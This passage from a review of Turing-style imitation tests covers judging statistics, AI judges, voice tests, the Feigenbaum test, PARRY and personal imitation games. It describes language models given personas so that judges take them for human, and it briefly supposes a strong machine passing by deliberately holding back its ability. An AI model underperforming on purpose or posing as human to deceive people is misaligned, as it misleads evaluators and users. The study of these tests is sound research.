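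Small tests can detect large differences. In Canterbury, the judges were right in 36 of the 37 machine games, so the true rate at which GPT-4-Turbo fooled such judges was probably below 14%. When the result is closer to even, a test of that size provides little evidence.

Wellyanto and colleagues ran into this problem with a game in which a language model imitates a particular person, one of the researchers, for judges who know him. The judges chose the model over the man's friends in 7 of 10 rounds. When the model played against the man himself, they picked the man in 13 of 20. If the judges had been guessing, splits at least this uneven would occur about 34% and 26% of the time, respectively. The researchers call their study "powered only for large effects" and treat the results as suggestive.

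Small samples can also make people too confident that a machine has failed. In the ten-game test in which judges caught ChatGPT-4 nine times, Restrepo Echavarría calculated that guessing would produce exactly nine correct verdicts less than 1% of the time, and concluded that the chance of being wrong to fail the machine was below 1%. Giunti pointed out that this is the probability of the result if the judges were guessing, not the probability that they were guessing. He also found that the calculation should include every outcome at least as unlikely, which adds ten, one and no correct verdicts and raises the figure to 2.1%. That is still significant at the 5% level, but the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 99%.

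### The identification ratio

Segersven and Henttonen reported their result as an *identification ratio*, which sociologists use in imitation games where outsiders pretend to belong to a group:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ all verdicts

The ratio is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all verdicts, including undecided ones. A judge who gave the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if right and wrong verdicts are equal in number, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For the Finnish test it is (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. It would be 0.95 for the Canterbury machine games and −0.46 for all the five-minute games of GPT-4.5 with its persona. Negative values make it possible to distinguish judges who can't tell humans from machines from judges whose clues point the wrong way.

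Undecided verdicts, however, pull the ratio towards zero. If ten judges were right, two were wrong and 24 were undecided, the ratio would be 0.22, even though five-sixths of the judges who decided were right. A ratio near zero can therefore mean either that judges were wrong about as often as they were right or that most of them declined to guess. Reports of the ratio should also give the three counts, as the Finnish researchers did.

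### The habit of answering "human"

In a three-party test, the judge must pick one witness as the machine, so a general tendency to trust witnesses doesn't raise the machine's score. In a two-party test, a judge can call every witness human, so the score depends partly on whether the judge can tell machines from people and partly on which answer the judge tends to give.

Three invented panels of judges show the effect:

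| Panel | Calls the machine human | Calls a person human | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80% | 80% | No |
| Suspicious | 20% | 20% | No |
| Discerning | 50% | 90% | Yes |

By the 50% mark, the machine passes with the trusting and discerning panels and fails with the suspicious panel. Only the discerning panel can tell the machine from a person.

Psychologists separate the two things with *signal detection theory*, a method for measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise. *H* is the share of machines that judges call machines, and *F* is the share of people whom they call machines. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

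d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A *d′* of 0 means that judges cannot discriminate at all. Both the trusting and the suspicious panel score 0, and the discerning panel scores 1.28. A separate number measures the judges' leaning. For GPT-4 in 2024, *H* was 46% and *F* was 33%, which gives a *d′* of 0.34. The judges could tell GPT-4 from people a little, and they leaned towards "human". In the 2023 test the judges leaned towards "machine", perhaps because they thought that few people were online.

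An average *d′* near zero can hide a few good judges among many poor ones. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) therefore calculated *d′* separately for each participant as well as for the whole group.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as the same

An experiment cannot prove that two rates are exactly equal, but it can show that they differ by less than some amount that matters. This is called *equivalence testing*. The researcher first sets a margin, for example that a win rate between 40% and 60% counts as the same as 50%. The researcher then tests whether the true rate is above 40% and whether it is below 60%, and concludes that the rates are equivalent only if the data support both. A small experiment is therefore unlikely to pass, because a few games usually can't rule out a true rate below 40% or above 60%.

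*BEAGLE* (2026), a paper about a program that simulates students' work, includes a test of this kind. Seventy-one people judged whether pieces of work came from a real student or the program, and 450 of their 852 answers (52.8%) were right. This was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.053), but one more right answer would probably have made it significant, so the finding is a weak basis for a claim. The judges also leaned towards "real", recognising 63% of the real work but only 43% of the simulated work.

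The researchers then set a margin of 0.3 either side of zero and found that *d′*, which was 0.15 in their data, lay within it (p = 0.038). An unbiased judge with a *d′* of 0.3 is right about 56% of the time, so that was the highest accuracy they would treat as equivalent to chance. With a margin of 0.2, the same data would have failed the test. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards they can choose one wide enough to pass.

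Another approach is to report the tightest margin that the data support and let readers decide whether it is tight enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this approach because it had more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many, even a trivial difference from chance is statistically significant, and the ordinary test would fail a machine because of it.

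The Finnish test can show equivalence to 50% only within about 16 points either way. Showing it within ten points would take about 215 decided verdicts, even if the judges' true accuracy were exactly 50%. GPT-4's 2023 score of 49.7% came from 855 games, enough to support a margin of about three points. But people scored 66% in that two-party test, so 50% was the wrong benchmark for a pass.

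## Judging recorded answers, by people and by machines

A judge in a live test can follow up a suspicious answer, but people often encounter machine-written text without being able to question the writer, as when they read an exchange between two strangers on social media. To study this situation, researchers collect answers or conversations and show them to judges afterwards. Several people can then judge the same transcript, and so can a computer program.

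### Reading someone else's interview

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, took 500 transcripts, half with a human witness, from the two-party games that Jones and Bergen ran on a public website in 2023. 109 psychology undergraduates read 50 transcripts each and said whether the witness was a person or a machine. The researchers call this a *displaced* Turing test because the judge was not present for the conversation.

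The live judges had been right in 64.8% of these games, but the readers were right only 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The most convincing version of GPT-4 had passed as human with 51% of the live judges and passed with 78% of the readers. The readers identified real people as human only 58% of the time, less often than they did this version of GPT-4.

The readers, who were students earning course credit, recognised people and ELIZA about as well as the live judges, who were volunteers from social media. The students did worse only on the GPT witnesses. They may have tried less hard than the volunteers, but careless reading would probably have lowered their accuracy on all three kinds of witness.

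The readers had the answers to a real interrogator's questions, but they could not ask follow-up questions or see how long a reply took. Surprisingly, they did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that this is because live judges could end a game early, and may have done so once they felt sure. Short transcripts would then be the most likely to contain a giveaway.

### Six tasks and 72,191 verdicts

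Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of recorded answers, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Their September 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, has the same totals and gives the results for each task.

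In three language tasks, people and machines wrote a caption for a picture, responded to a word with the first word that came to mind, or chatted with a partner for up to 24 messages. In two vision tasks, they named the main colour of a picture or listed three things in it. In a third, researchers tracked people's eyes as they looked at a picture or searched it for an object, and machines predicted where a person would look. In each test, a judge saw one answer and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Half of the answers were human.

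| Task | Judges recognised people's answers | Judges recognised machines' answers | Judges' average | Trained program's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | Well ahead of people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Behind people |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

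On every task, people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though many of the machines were several years old. When GPT-4o, a newer model, did all six tasks without special training, the averages were between 44% and 56%.

A low score can also mean that the judges don't know what to look for. Few people know what a human gaze looks like when it is drawn on a picture. When the researchers laid identical gaze patterns over different pictures, the judges were right only half the time, though they noticed something wrong 82% of the time when the gaze stayed on a single point. The machines' success at imitating eye movements is therefore weaker evidence than their success at conversation, which the judges had practised all their lives.

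Judges who learned after each answer whether they had been right did not improve significantly. Knowledge of AI helped a little, because 33 AI experts correctly identified more of the machines' answers than other judges did, but they were no better at recognising people's.

### Doing the task well and seeming human

Developers usually score a caption by how closely it matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. Zhang and colleagues compared two such scores, BLEU and CIDEr, with how often judges recognised each captioning system as a machine, and found a weak link. The system GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP fooled more judges. Other pairs of systems fooled judges equally often but had quite different scores.

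A person's answer can be wrong, and a machine's correct answer can be unlike anything a person would write. In one example, a dog is so well hidden in a picture that people take it for a wolf. A machine that also answers "wolf" is wrong but has imitated people well. GPT-4, by contrast, described one striking picture accurately but missed part of what made it striking to people.

The evidence that performance on a task is weakly linked to passing as human comes mainly from captions, and from only a handful of systems. When the task was listing objects, the best imitator, Detectron, also did very well on the standard measures of accuracy. It fooled judges 49% of the time, compared with 35% for the next best system. Being good at a task may therefore help a machine pass as human in some tasks but not in others.

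### Letting the judge ask

Zhang and colleagues were surprised at how well machines did in the recorded conversations, so they built a phone app for live ones. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, then said which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the researchers asked the human players to imitate a machine.

GPT-3.5 had been one of the better imitators in the recorded conversations, where it discussed set topics such as films and sport with a partner who was not trying to expose it. In the live games, judges could ask about age and family or bring up chemistry, which a machine discusses more easily than most people. Some questions made the model refuse to answer and say that it was an AI program.

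The live version therefore shows the value of questioning, but it also differed from the recorded one in other ways. The judge compared two witnesses instead of rating one, which probably makes the task easier. Even in the recorded conversations, judges caught a machine 56% of the time when it was talking to a person, but only 43% of the time when it was talking to another machine. In the live games, the length and timing of replies also gave the machine away, although the researchers had limited their length and added delays.

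A follow-up experiment used Llama-3-70B instead of GPT-3.5, with its safeguards disabled so that it would no longer refuse questions. In 188 games with 28 judges, the judges were no longer perfect, but they caught the machine more often as the conversation went on. Questions help most when the machine's answers give it away. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, live judges could ask GPT-4.5 whatever they liked, but when it used a teenage persona, they still judged it to be the human 73% of the time.

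### Agreeing with a machine

A reader's guess about who wrote an answer may also affect what they think of it. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected answers to moral dilemmas from people and language models. Both tended to reject utilitarian choices, such as sacrificing one person to save several, but the models' answers depended more on whether the dilemma was framed in personal terms. Another 230 people then read the answers, guessed whether each was a machine's and said whether they agreed with it. They preferred the models' answers to the moral dilemmas but agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine.

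This may be prejudice against machines. But the participants guessed the source themselves, so the influence could also run the other way, with people who dislike an answer deciding that no person would have written it. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by labelling answers "human" or "AI" at random and checking whether the label alone changes how much people agree with them.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a later series of experiments that Google DeepMind published in August, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices. They identified whether a person or a model had written them more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. Overall, they did not agree with one source more than the other, so the earlier preference for the models' answers may depend on which dilemmas and models the researchers choose.

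### Programs in the judge's seat

Researchers call a test with a machine as the judge an *inverted Turing test*, a name that comes from a 1996 proposal by Stuart Watt. The programs that scored so well in the last column of the table are simple classifiers. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the classifier then learns from labelled examples which numbers tend to go with human answers and which with machine answers. The program that judged captions had no access to the pictures, yet it beat people who could see them. The one that judged conversations was given one sentence at a time, while the human judges had the whole exchange.

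Much of this advantage comes from training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the caption program only 40 labelled examples, about as many as people saw in the trials with feedback, people did better than the program. People and programs did about equally well in conversation, while the programs still did better in word association, object lists and eye movements. The programs did worse at judging a machine whose answers they had not trained on, and in conversation they then did slightly worse than people.

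Programs and people notice different things. Blenderbot, an older Facebook chatbot, was the hardest machine for people to detect but the easiest for the judging program. When two copies of it chatted, people took them for human 67% of the time, more often than they did with two real people.

Language models can also judge without training on examples, but in 2024 they did so badly. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 500 transcripts as their students, and it was right 36% of the time. It judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 71% of cases, but real people in only 35%. GPT-3.5 was right 31% of the time, though both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

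GPT-4 improved to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could look back at its earlier verdicts, even though nobody told it which were right. The students' overall accuracy was 48.6%. Rathi and colleagues say GPT-4 matched the students' 58.2%, but that figure is how often the students recognised real people. Fifty transcripts are also too few to settle whether GPT-4 or the students did better.

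By 2026 the best models had become much better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* gives a judge two transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party games, one with a human witness and one with a machine, and asks which witness is human. GPT-3.5 got 40% of the 557 pairs right, GPT-4 48%, GPT-5.1 up to 68% and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best language model, with 78%. Giving it more computing time for reasoning made little difference, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the maximum amount (58%) than with none (63%).

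Personas fooled the language models as well as people:

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The human figures appear to come from the verdicts of the live judges in the original games. Those judges chose the questions and saw the replies arrive, but still did worse than models that read the transcripts afterwards.

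The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It was right for 89% of the pairs when it saw only the witness's messages, and the persona prompts hardly affected its accuracy. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are to a language model, because such models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. A persona changes the tone of the replies but apparently leaves enough of this pattern for GPTZero to detect.

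GPTZero did better with paired transcripts because it only had to pick the more human-looking one. When it had to label each transcript separately, it was right just 77% of the time.

These scores may overstate the newest judges' ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after the machines they judged, so their training data may include text those machines wrote or the published transcripts. The witnesses were also being interrogated, which probably made them easier to judge than machines in ordinary conversation. However, conversation length alone cannot explain GPTZero's success, since none of the top judges did steadily better as the conversations grew longer.

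Machines did much worse as judges in another test. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. If each chatbot had to label every participant "human" or "AI", a result that low would mean that the chatbots almost always answered "human". The paired format of Inverse Turing Bench does not allow a judge to do that.

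### Voices

Turing had his players type so that their voices would not give them away. *Human or Machine?* used spoken conversations instead, and human judges did better than AI judges. The researchers recorded volunteers talking to nine speech systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They added two-person scripts read by speech software and conversations between people. Listeners then said whether one of the speakers was human. The nine systems passed as human 7% to 31% of the time, while real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

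The researchers discarded recordings in which a system said it was an AI, and many human conversations full of interruptions, which most of the systems could not imitate. Both steps made the task harder, but listeners still classified 73% of the recordings correctly.

Nine ready-made AI models that could process sound averaged only 45% on the same task. Two thirds of the test recordings contained a machine or synthetic voice, so a judge who answered "machine" every time would have scored 67%, more than the best of the nine models (63%) and not far below people. Separate results for the two kinds of recording are more informative. On average, the models called real people human 62% of the time and the speech systems human 60% of the time, so they could hardly tell them apart. People called the speech systems human only 16% of the time.

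The models were also strongly biased toward one answer. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human conversations but only one of the 144 synthetic ones. Another model, SeaLLMs-Audio, classified nearly every speaker as a machine.

The researchers then trained their own judge, which was right 96% of the time. They first had people rate recordings on 18 features, such as rhythm, stress on the right words, breathing, fillers like "um", and excessive agreement. They trained a model to predict these ratings, and a simple formula combined the predictions into a verdict. The judge also caught 93% of the synthetic conversations, a type it had not trained on. Training the same model on the verdicts alone gave only 57%.

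The ratings explain why people did so much better with voices than with text. The speech systems were nearly as good as people at staying coherent and remembering the conversation, but their rhythm was too regular and they sounded flat and overeager. A persona prompt can specify slang and spelling mistakes, but it has much less effect on how a voice sounds. Listeners who knew AI best were right 79% of the time and those who knew it least 64%, whereas familiarity with chatbots had made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's typed games.

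### Detecting a machine without understanding it

Watt wanted his inverted test to measure *naive psychology*, people's inborn tendency to recognise minds like their own and credit others with thoughts. A machine judge passes if it spots the machines that human judges spot and misses the ones they miss. Watt thought that a judge more accurate than people might have a different kind of intelligence.

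GPTZero does not fit this pattern. It catches the personas that fool most people, but it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught every time. ELIZA's replies come from a script, so they lack the statistical pattern of a language model's text. A reader who considers whether the replies make sense will usually notice the problem, but GPTZero doesn't check for that. William Hager and his colleagues, who built Inverse Turing Bench, conclude that if a program can detect machines this well without any idea of a mind, success at detection is doubtful evidence of one.

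The language models look more like human judges, since a persona lowers their scores too. But judges with similar scores can reach different verdicts. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 and the students agreed on only 56% of the transcripts, little more than chance would produce, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on 69%. The models had similar ideas of what people are like, which differed from the students' ideas. Yet the models and the students gave much the same reasons, calling a witness a machine because its replies seemed unnatural and human because its tone was informal. A judge's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to how it reached its verdict.

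Even matching people's verdicts case by case would not show that a machine understands minds. People often decide by slang, spelling or a missing comma, as the Finnish judges did, and a program could learn those habits from enough human verdicts.

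## Experts asked to spot the machine

Ordinary judges often decide by slang, spelling or tone, all of which a persona prompt can supply. In an expert identification test, the judge can also check the content. Psychiatrists, rock climbers and one man's friends have all served as judges, with very uneven success.

### The Feigenbaum test

Nobody appears to have run the Feigenbaum test. Edward Feigenbaum proposed it in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), after almost forty years of work on expert systems, which are programs that solve hard problems in one narrow field using a large store of knowledge about it. Some were very good, and NATO's air operations centre used one during the Bosnian campaign. But none could have passed Turing's test, because none could talk about anything outside its field.

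Feigenbaum thought this unfair to the programs. Human intelligence consists of many abilities, and Turing's judge has to fuse them all into a single verdict on how human the witness seems. A program that could devise physical theories as well as Einstein but handled ordinary language badly would fail. His own test works like this:

1. The organisers choose three fields in natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology.
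2. In each field, one player is a member of the US national academies and the other is the computer.
3. The judge is another academy member from the same field, who does not know which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague.
4. The judge says which player is the colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs of academicians to get better statistics.
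5. The computer passes if, in at least one of the three fields, the judge cannot choose reliably.

The organisers may also limit the conversation to the field's technical jargon, so that a poor command of everyday language does not give the computer away.

Feigenbaum's test is meant to separate depth from breadth. Turing's judge can raise any subject, so a machine needs an enormous stock of everyday knowledge, which Feigenbaum considered far harder to build than a good reasoner. He wanted to test the quality of reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me". This is also why one field out of three is enough, since nobody expects a molecular biologist to be competent in astrophysics.

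The separation is less clean than he suggested. His main lesson from expert systems was that knowledge matters more than reasoning. He wrote that if he fell ill in his office at Stanford, he would ask his colleagues to rush him to the medical school, not to the mathematics department with its powerful reasoners. He also expected that a computer that did well in his test would do so largely because of its knowledge of the field. The test therefore measures both deep knowledge of a narrow subject and the ability to reason about it, and a failure would not show which was missing.

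The pass mark is also loose. Feigenbaum adapted it from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had set the goal of winning the imitation game 30% of the time, but he did not say how many games it takes to show that a judge can "reliably" spot the computer. If each of the three judges gives only one verdict and is right 80% of the time, a computer that experts usually recognise would pass about half the time, because at least one judge would be wrong in 49% of tests (1 − 0.8³).

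Feigenbaum expected machines to acquire deep expertise before broad knowledge. Language models acquired broad knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, and they were fooling ordinary people in open conversation before anyone had run his narrower test with academicians.

### Too good to pass

Feigenbaum noticed the paradox that a machine could fail his test by being too intelligent. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, had speculated about an "ultraintelligent computer". Feigenbaum wrote that a judge could easily tell such a machine from an elite scientist, because it would offer theories and solutions that no human had reached and could explain them rigorously.

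So the judge's accuracy falls and then rises as machines improve. The judge might identify a poor program in 95% of games, one as good as the academicians in 50%, and one far better than them in 95% again. The score alone can't distinguish the first program from the last, but the judge's reasons can. The judge might identify the first because "this derivation is nonsense" and the last because "nobody knows how to derive this", so it would help to record the reasons along with the score.

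A very strong machine could pass by holding back, but then the test would reward it for hiding the depth that Feigenbaum set out to measure. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking the judge whose work is better instead of who did it.

### Psychiatrists and PARRY

Thirty years before Feigenbaum's proposal, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford tested PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient, on experts. Shieber's phrase "PARRY's finesse" comes from this program.

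PARRY compared each sentence from the interviewer with stored patterns and classed it as hostile, friendly or neutral. It kept three numbers, which stood for anger, fear and mistrust. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised anger, a threat of electric shocks raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly and neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited the current levels. If anger was high, for example, it might ask whether the interviewer knew what he was doing. When PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its topic or changed the subject. A suspicious patient might do any of these things, so the program's failures to understand looked like symptoms.

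Colby's group tested PARRY in several ways, which differed in what the judges knew and whether they could ask questions:

| Judges | Knew about a program? | Asked the questions? | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 psychiatrists (1971) | No | Yes | Rate paranoia | See below |
| 33 psychiatrists (1971) | No | No, read transcripts | Rate paranoia | See below |
| 41 psychiatrists (1972) | Yes | No, read transcripts | Pick out the program | 21 right |
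| 67 computer scientists (1972) | Yes | No, read transcripts | Pick out the program | 32 right |
| 10 psychiatrists (reported in 1981) | Yes | Yes | Pick out the program | 5 right |

In the first study, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, had each of eight psychiatrists interview a real patient and PARRY by teletype and rate how paranoid each seemed, from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts. Across both groups, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, 15 rated PARRY higher, and six gave them the same score. PARRY came in two versions, and the severe one, which had delusions about gangsters, seemed more paranoid than the mild one, as its makers had intended. The severe version outscored the patient in 11 of 17 comparisons, and the mild version did so in four of 24.

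The researchers did not tell the judges about the program because, in their experience, a judge who knows that one witness is a machine stops asking what a psychiatrist would ask and starts asking questions meant to identify the machine.

They also recorded the interviewers thinking aloud. When one psychiatrist asked PARRY "How do you mean?", it answered "Shouldn't I be?", and the psychiatrist remarked that the question hadn't worked too well. When a later reply also did not follow, the same psychiatrist noticed but thought the patient might have become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. A computer scientist would have seen a program failing to follow the conversation, but the psychiatrist had met many patients who talked like this. However, while Colby's group was developing PARRY, three clinicians diagnosed brain damage instead of paranoia because the program had misunderstood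 them so often.

In the second study, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf did tell the judges that a program was involved. They posted a pair of transcripts, one with a patient and one with PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Because psychiatrists might know patients but not programs, they sent the same material to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both results are what guessing would produce, although with groups this small the true accuracy could be as low as 36% or as high as 60% or more.

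This result does not show that PARRY could withstand expert questioning. The psychiatrists in the transcripts did not know about the program, so none of them asked anything designed to expose it, and the readers could not ask questions of their own. Colby and Hilf wrote that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computer science and would conduct the interviews themselves, and that the 1971 program would not pass such a test.

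A later experiment came closer to that. *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (Rapp, 1990), an online post summarising a 1981 article by Colby, reports that ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes, a few days apart. After every exchange they said whether they thought they were talking to a person or the program. Five identified PARRY correctly. That again matches guessing, but with only ten judges it is also consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%. Rapp also quotes a conversation in which PARRY, asked how it would pay for rent and food outside the hospital, replies that it is about eight o'clock. Such an answer would expose a program posing as almost anyone other than a psychiatric patient.

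### Talking like a physicist

For about twenty years, sociologists have run imitation games in which people pose as members of another group. Segersven and Mannila (2025), in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, give the example of Scots trying to distinguish other Scots from English people posing as Scottish. The method can also show how well an outsider has learnt the ways of a profession.

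The sociologist Harry Collins developed the Imitation Game to separate two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field, while people with *interactional expertise* can only discuss it fluently with those who do. You On AI Field Guide's *The Imitation Game (Collins)* describes a game in which judges with contributory expertise test whether an outsider can pass as one of them.

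In the most famous case, Collins himself passed as a gravitational wave physicist in 2006. He had spent years among the physicists who study these waves, which are ripples in space-time, but he had only observed their research and done none of it.

His success bears directly on what a machine proves by passing:

1. Collins answered questions about gravitational-wave physics well enough to pass as a specialist.
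2. He could not do the specialists' research.
3. So passing as a specialist in a question-and-answer test does not prove that one can do a specialist's work.

Collins's case shows that fluent talk does not imply practical competence, and the argument needs no assumption about machines. Block's look-up table and Searle's room are imaginary, and people disagree about what to say of them, but Collins is a real person, and nobody needs a theory of mind to see that he could not have run a gravitational-wave detector.

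Segersven and Henttonen argue that a fluent impostor has to know more than critics assume when they make the usual objection to Turing's test, that passing shows only surface mimicry. People normally acquire this knowledge by taking part in a community for a long time, and much of it is tacit, meaning that members could not easily write it down. In an earlier study that they cite, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland still found it hard to pass as majority Finns. A pass is therefore evidence that the impostor knows how insiders talk and what they take for granted. For a receptionist at a physics laboratory, or a journalist who covers physics, that may be most of the competence the job requires.

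How much the gap between talking and doing matters also depends on the field. Mathematicians work largely by writing arguments, so a judge who sets a new problem and gets back a correct proof has seen the player do mathematics. Climbers work on rock, so typed answers can't show that a player can climb. Experimental physics lies somewhere between the two. Feigenbaum's test partly avoids Collins's objection because the judges set problems and ask for new theories, and a player with only interactional expertise would soon be stuck. If the judges only discussed the latest results, the test would measure only interactional expertise.

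According to Segersven and Henttonen, judges identify the impostor when their ability to find criteria that separate members from outsiders exceeds the impostor's fluency. Belonging to the group doesn't guarantee success. The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY knew their subject thoroughly, but their criteria for paranoia also fitted a program that lost track of the conversation.

### Climbers and programmers

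Segersven and Arminen applied the method to a language model in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025). Rock climbers asked ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber any questions they liked and tried to tell which was which. The model passed in several areas of conversation, but the climbers could identify it by its answers about bodily experience, such as fear and the discipline of training.

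The judges' expertise helped here because a climber knows what it is like to be frightened halfway up a wall and can tell whether an account of it sounds real. The study was a pilot, so it is better evidence of which questions work than of how often climbers would identify the machine.

In the Finnish test of 2026, by contrast, judges who relied on a witness's experience of the physical world did no better than guessing. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 is newer than the model the climbers questioned, in which case climbers should now fail too. Another is that the Finnish judges asked about ordinary life, which people have written about far more than what training for a hard climb does to the fingers and the nerves. In that case, climbers should still succeed. The contrast may also be due to chance, since few of the Finnish verdicts rested on physical experience.

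Segersven and Mannila have since turned the method into a browser game intended for schools and workplaces, and have tried out early versions with student teachers, linguistics students and working programmers. In one exchange they print, a programmer asked how each witness deals with being stuck. The model listed the recommended steps in order, from reading the error messages to asking colleagues for advice. The human said it depended on the problem, then described searching existing code or the web and finally asking a colleague who might know.

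The judge correctly picked the second answer as the human's because its writer recognised that different problems need different approaches, and because the first answer had so many commas that it read like a list. Anyone could have noticed the commas, and a line in the prompt could have removed them, but the first reason draws on the judge's work experience. The model's answer contained no errors and might have come from a textbook, but it did not sound like someone remembering what they did last week. This single exchange was chosen as an illustration, so it cannot show how often programmers notice this kind of difference.

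### Judges who know one person

A judge can also be an expert on an individual. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained the language model GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and took four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best. Then 425 people, including 25 experts on Dennett's work, tried to pick his answer from the five.

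In a line-up of this kind, a judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time, so one who is right half the time is doing far better than chance. The line-up also gives the machine four attempts to produce one convincing answer, which makes the judge's task harder than in a single comparison.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a longer line-up to test whether it matters how well the judge knows the person being imitated. A volunteer gave them about 72,000 private messages spanning more than ten years, which they used to build five imitators from the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained further on the messages. Two used the unchanged model but looked up relevant old messages before each reply, each with a different search method. The last two each combined the extra training with one of the search methods.

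The volunteer and the imitators all answered 60 questions, half of them everyday conversation and half about opinions and preferences. Judges saw the six answers in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Five were strangers, who received only a short profile covering education, work and basic personal details.

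The friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any imitation, and its lead over the best imitator was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The strangers, however, significantly preferred the answers of one imitator, which looked up old messages but had no extra training, to the volunteer's own. Imitators of that type did worst with the friends.

Extra training taught the model to write in the volunteer's short, casual style. Looking up old messages gave it the volunteer's opinions but left it sounding like an assistant. When asked about films, for example, the trained model replied briefly that it was into mysteries and sci-fi, while the one that searched old messages named *The Lord of the Rings* in a sentence that could have come from anyone. Unlike strangers, friends knew how the volunteer talks, and they marked down answers that had the right opinion in the wrong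 style. The imitators that did best with friends combined both methods.

So the friends' knowledge helped even though they couldn't ask questions and had only short written answers to judge. But the evidence comes from 12 judges and one volunteer, and the significance tests treat each comparison as independent although the same few people made them all. The model was also small, and a larger one might have come closer to the volunteer's answers.

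Wellyanto and colleagues let the judges talk to the witnesses in their Personal Imitation Game. They first tested only people, to find out how well friends recognise each other in text. In ten groups of three friends, one acted as the *target*, another impersonated the target, and the third had up to ten minutes to work out which was which. The judges were right in 17 of 30 games (57%), not clearly better than guessing.

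That is a poor score for people who all said they knew each other well, and the rules partly explain it. The three had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The organisers could disqualify anyone who asked personal questions off the topic, so that a judge couldn't simply ask what present they had given the target last year. The impersonator was also a friend who knew the target well. In the group with the closest friendships, the judges were wrong in all three games, while in the two next closest groups they were right every time. With so few groups this could be luck, but closeness can plausibly help the impersonator as well as the judge.

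The machine version imitated one of the researchers. The system gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro the results of his personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, it also looked up the most relevant passages in an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents had sent. Software delayed the replies and displayed them at typing speed. The judges, friends who had known him for two to 13 years, believed that every player was human, so like PARRY's first interviewers, they asked the questions they would ask a person.

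The friends tended to choose the machine over another friend and the man himself over the machine, but there were too few games to rule out guessing. Their comments afterwards were more informative than the scores. The machine overdid his style. It opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format, used too many emojis and said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, which he tends to save for the end. It also failed to argue back when a friend called it incompetent. A stranger would not have found any of this odd. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

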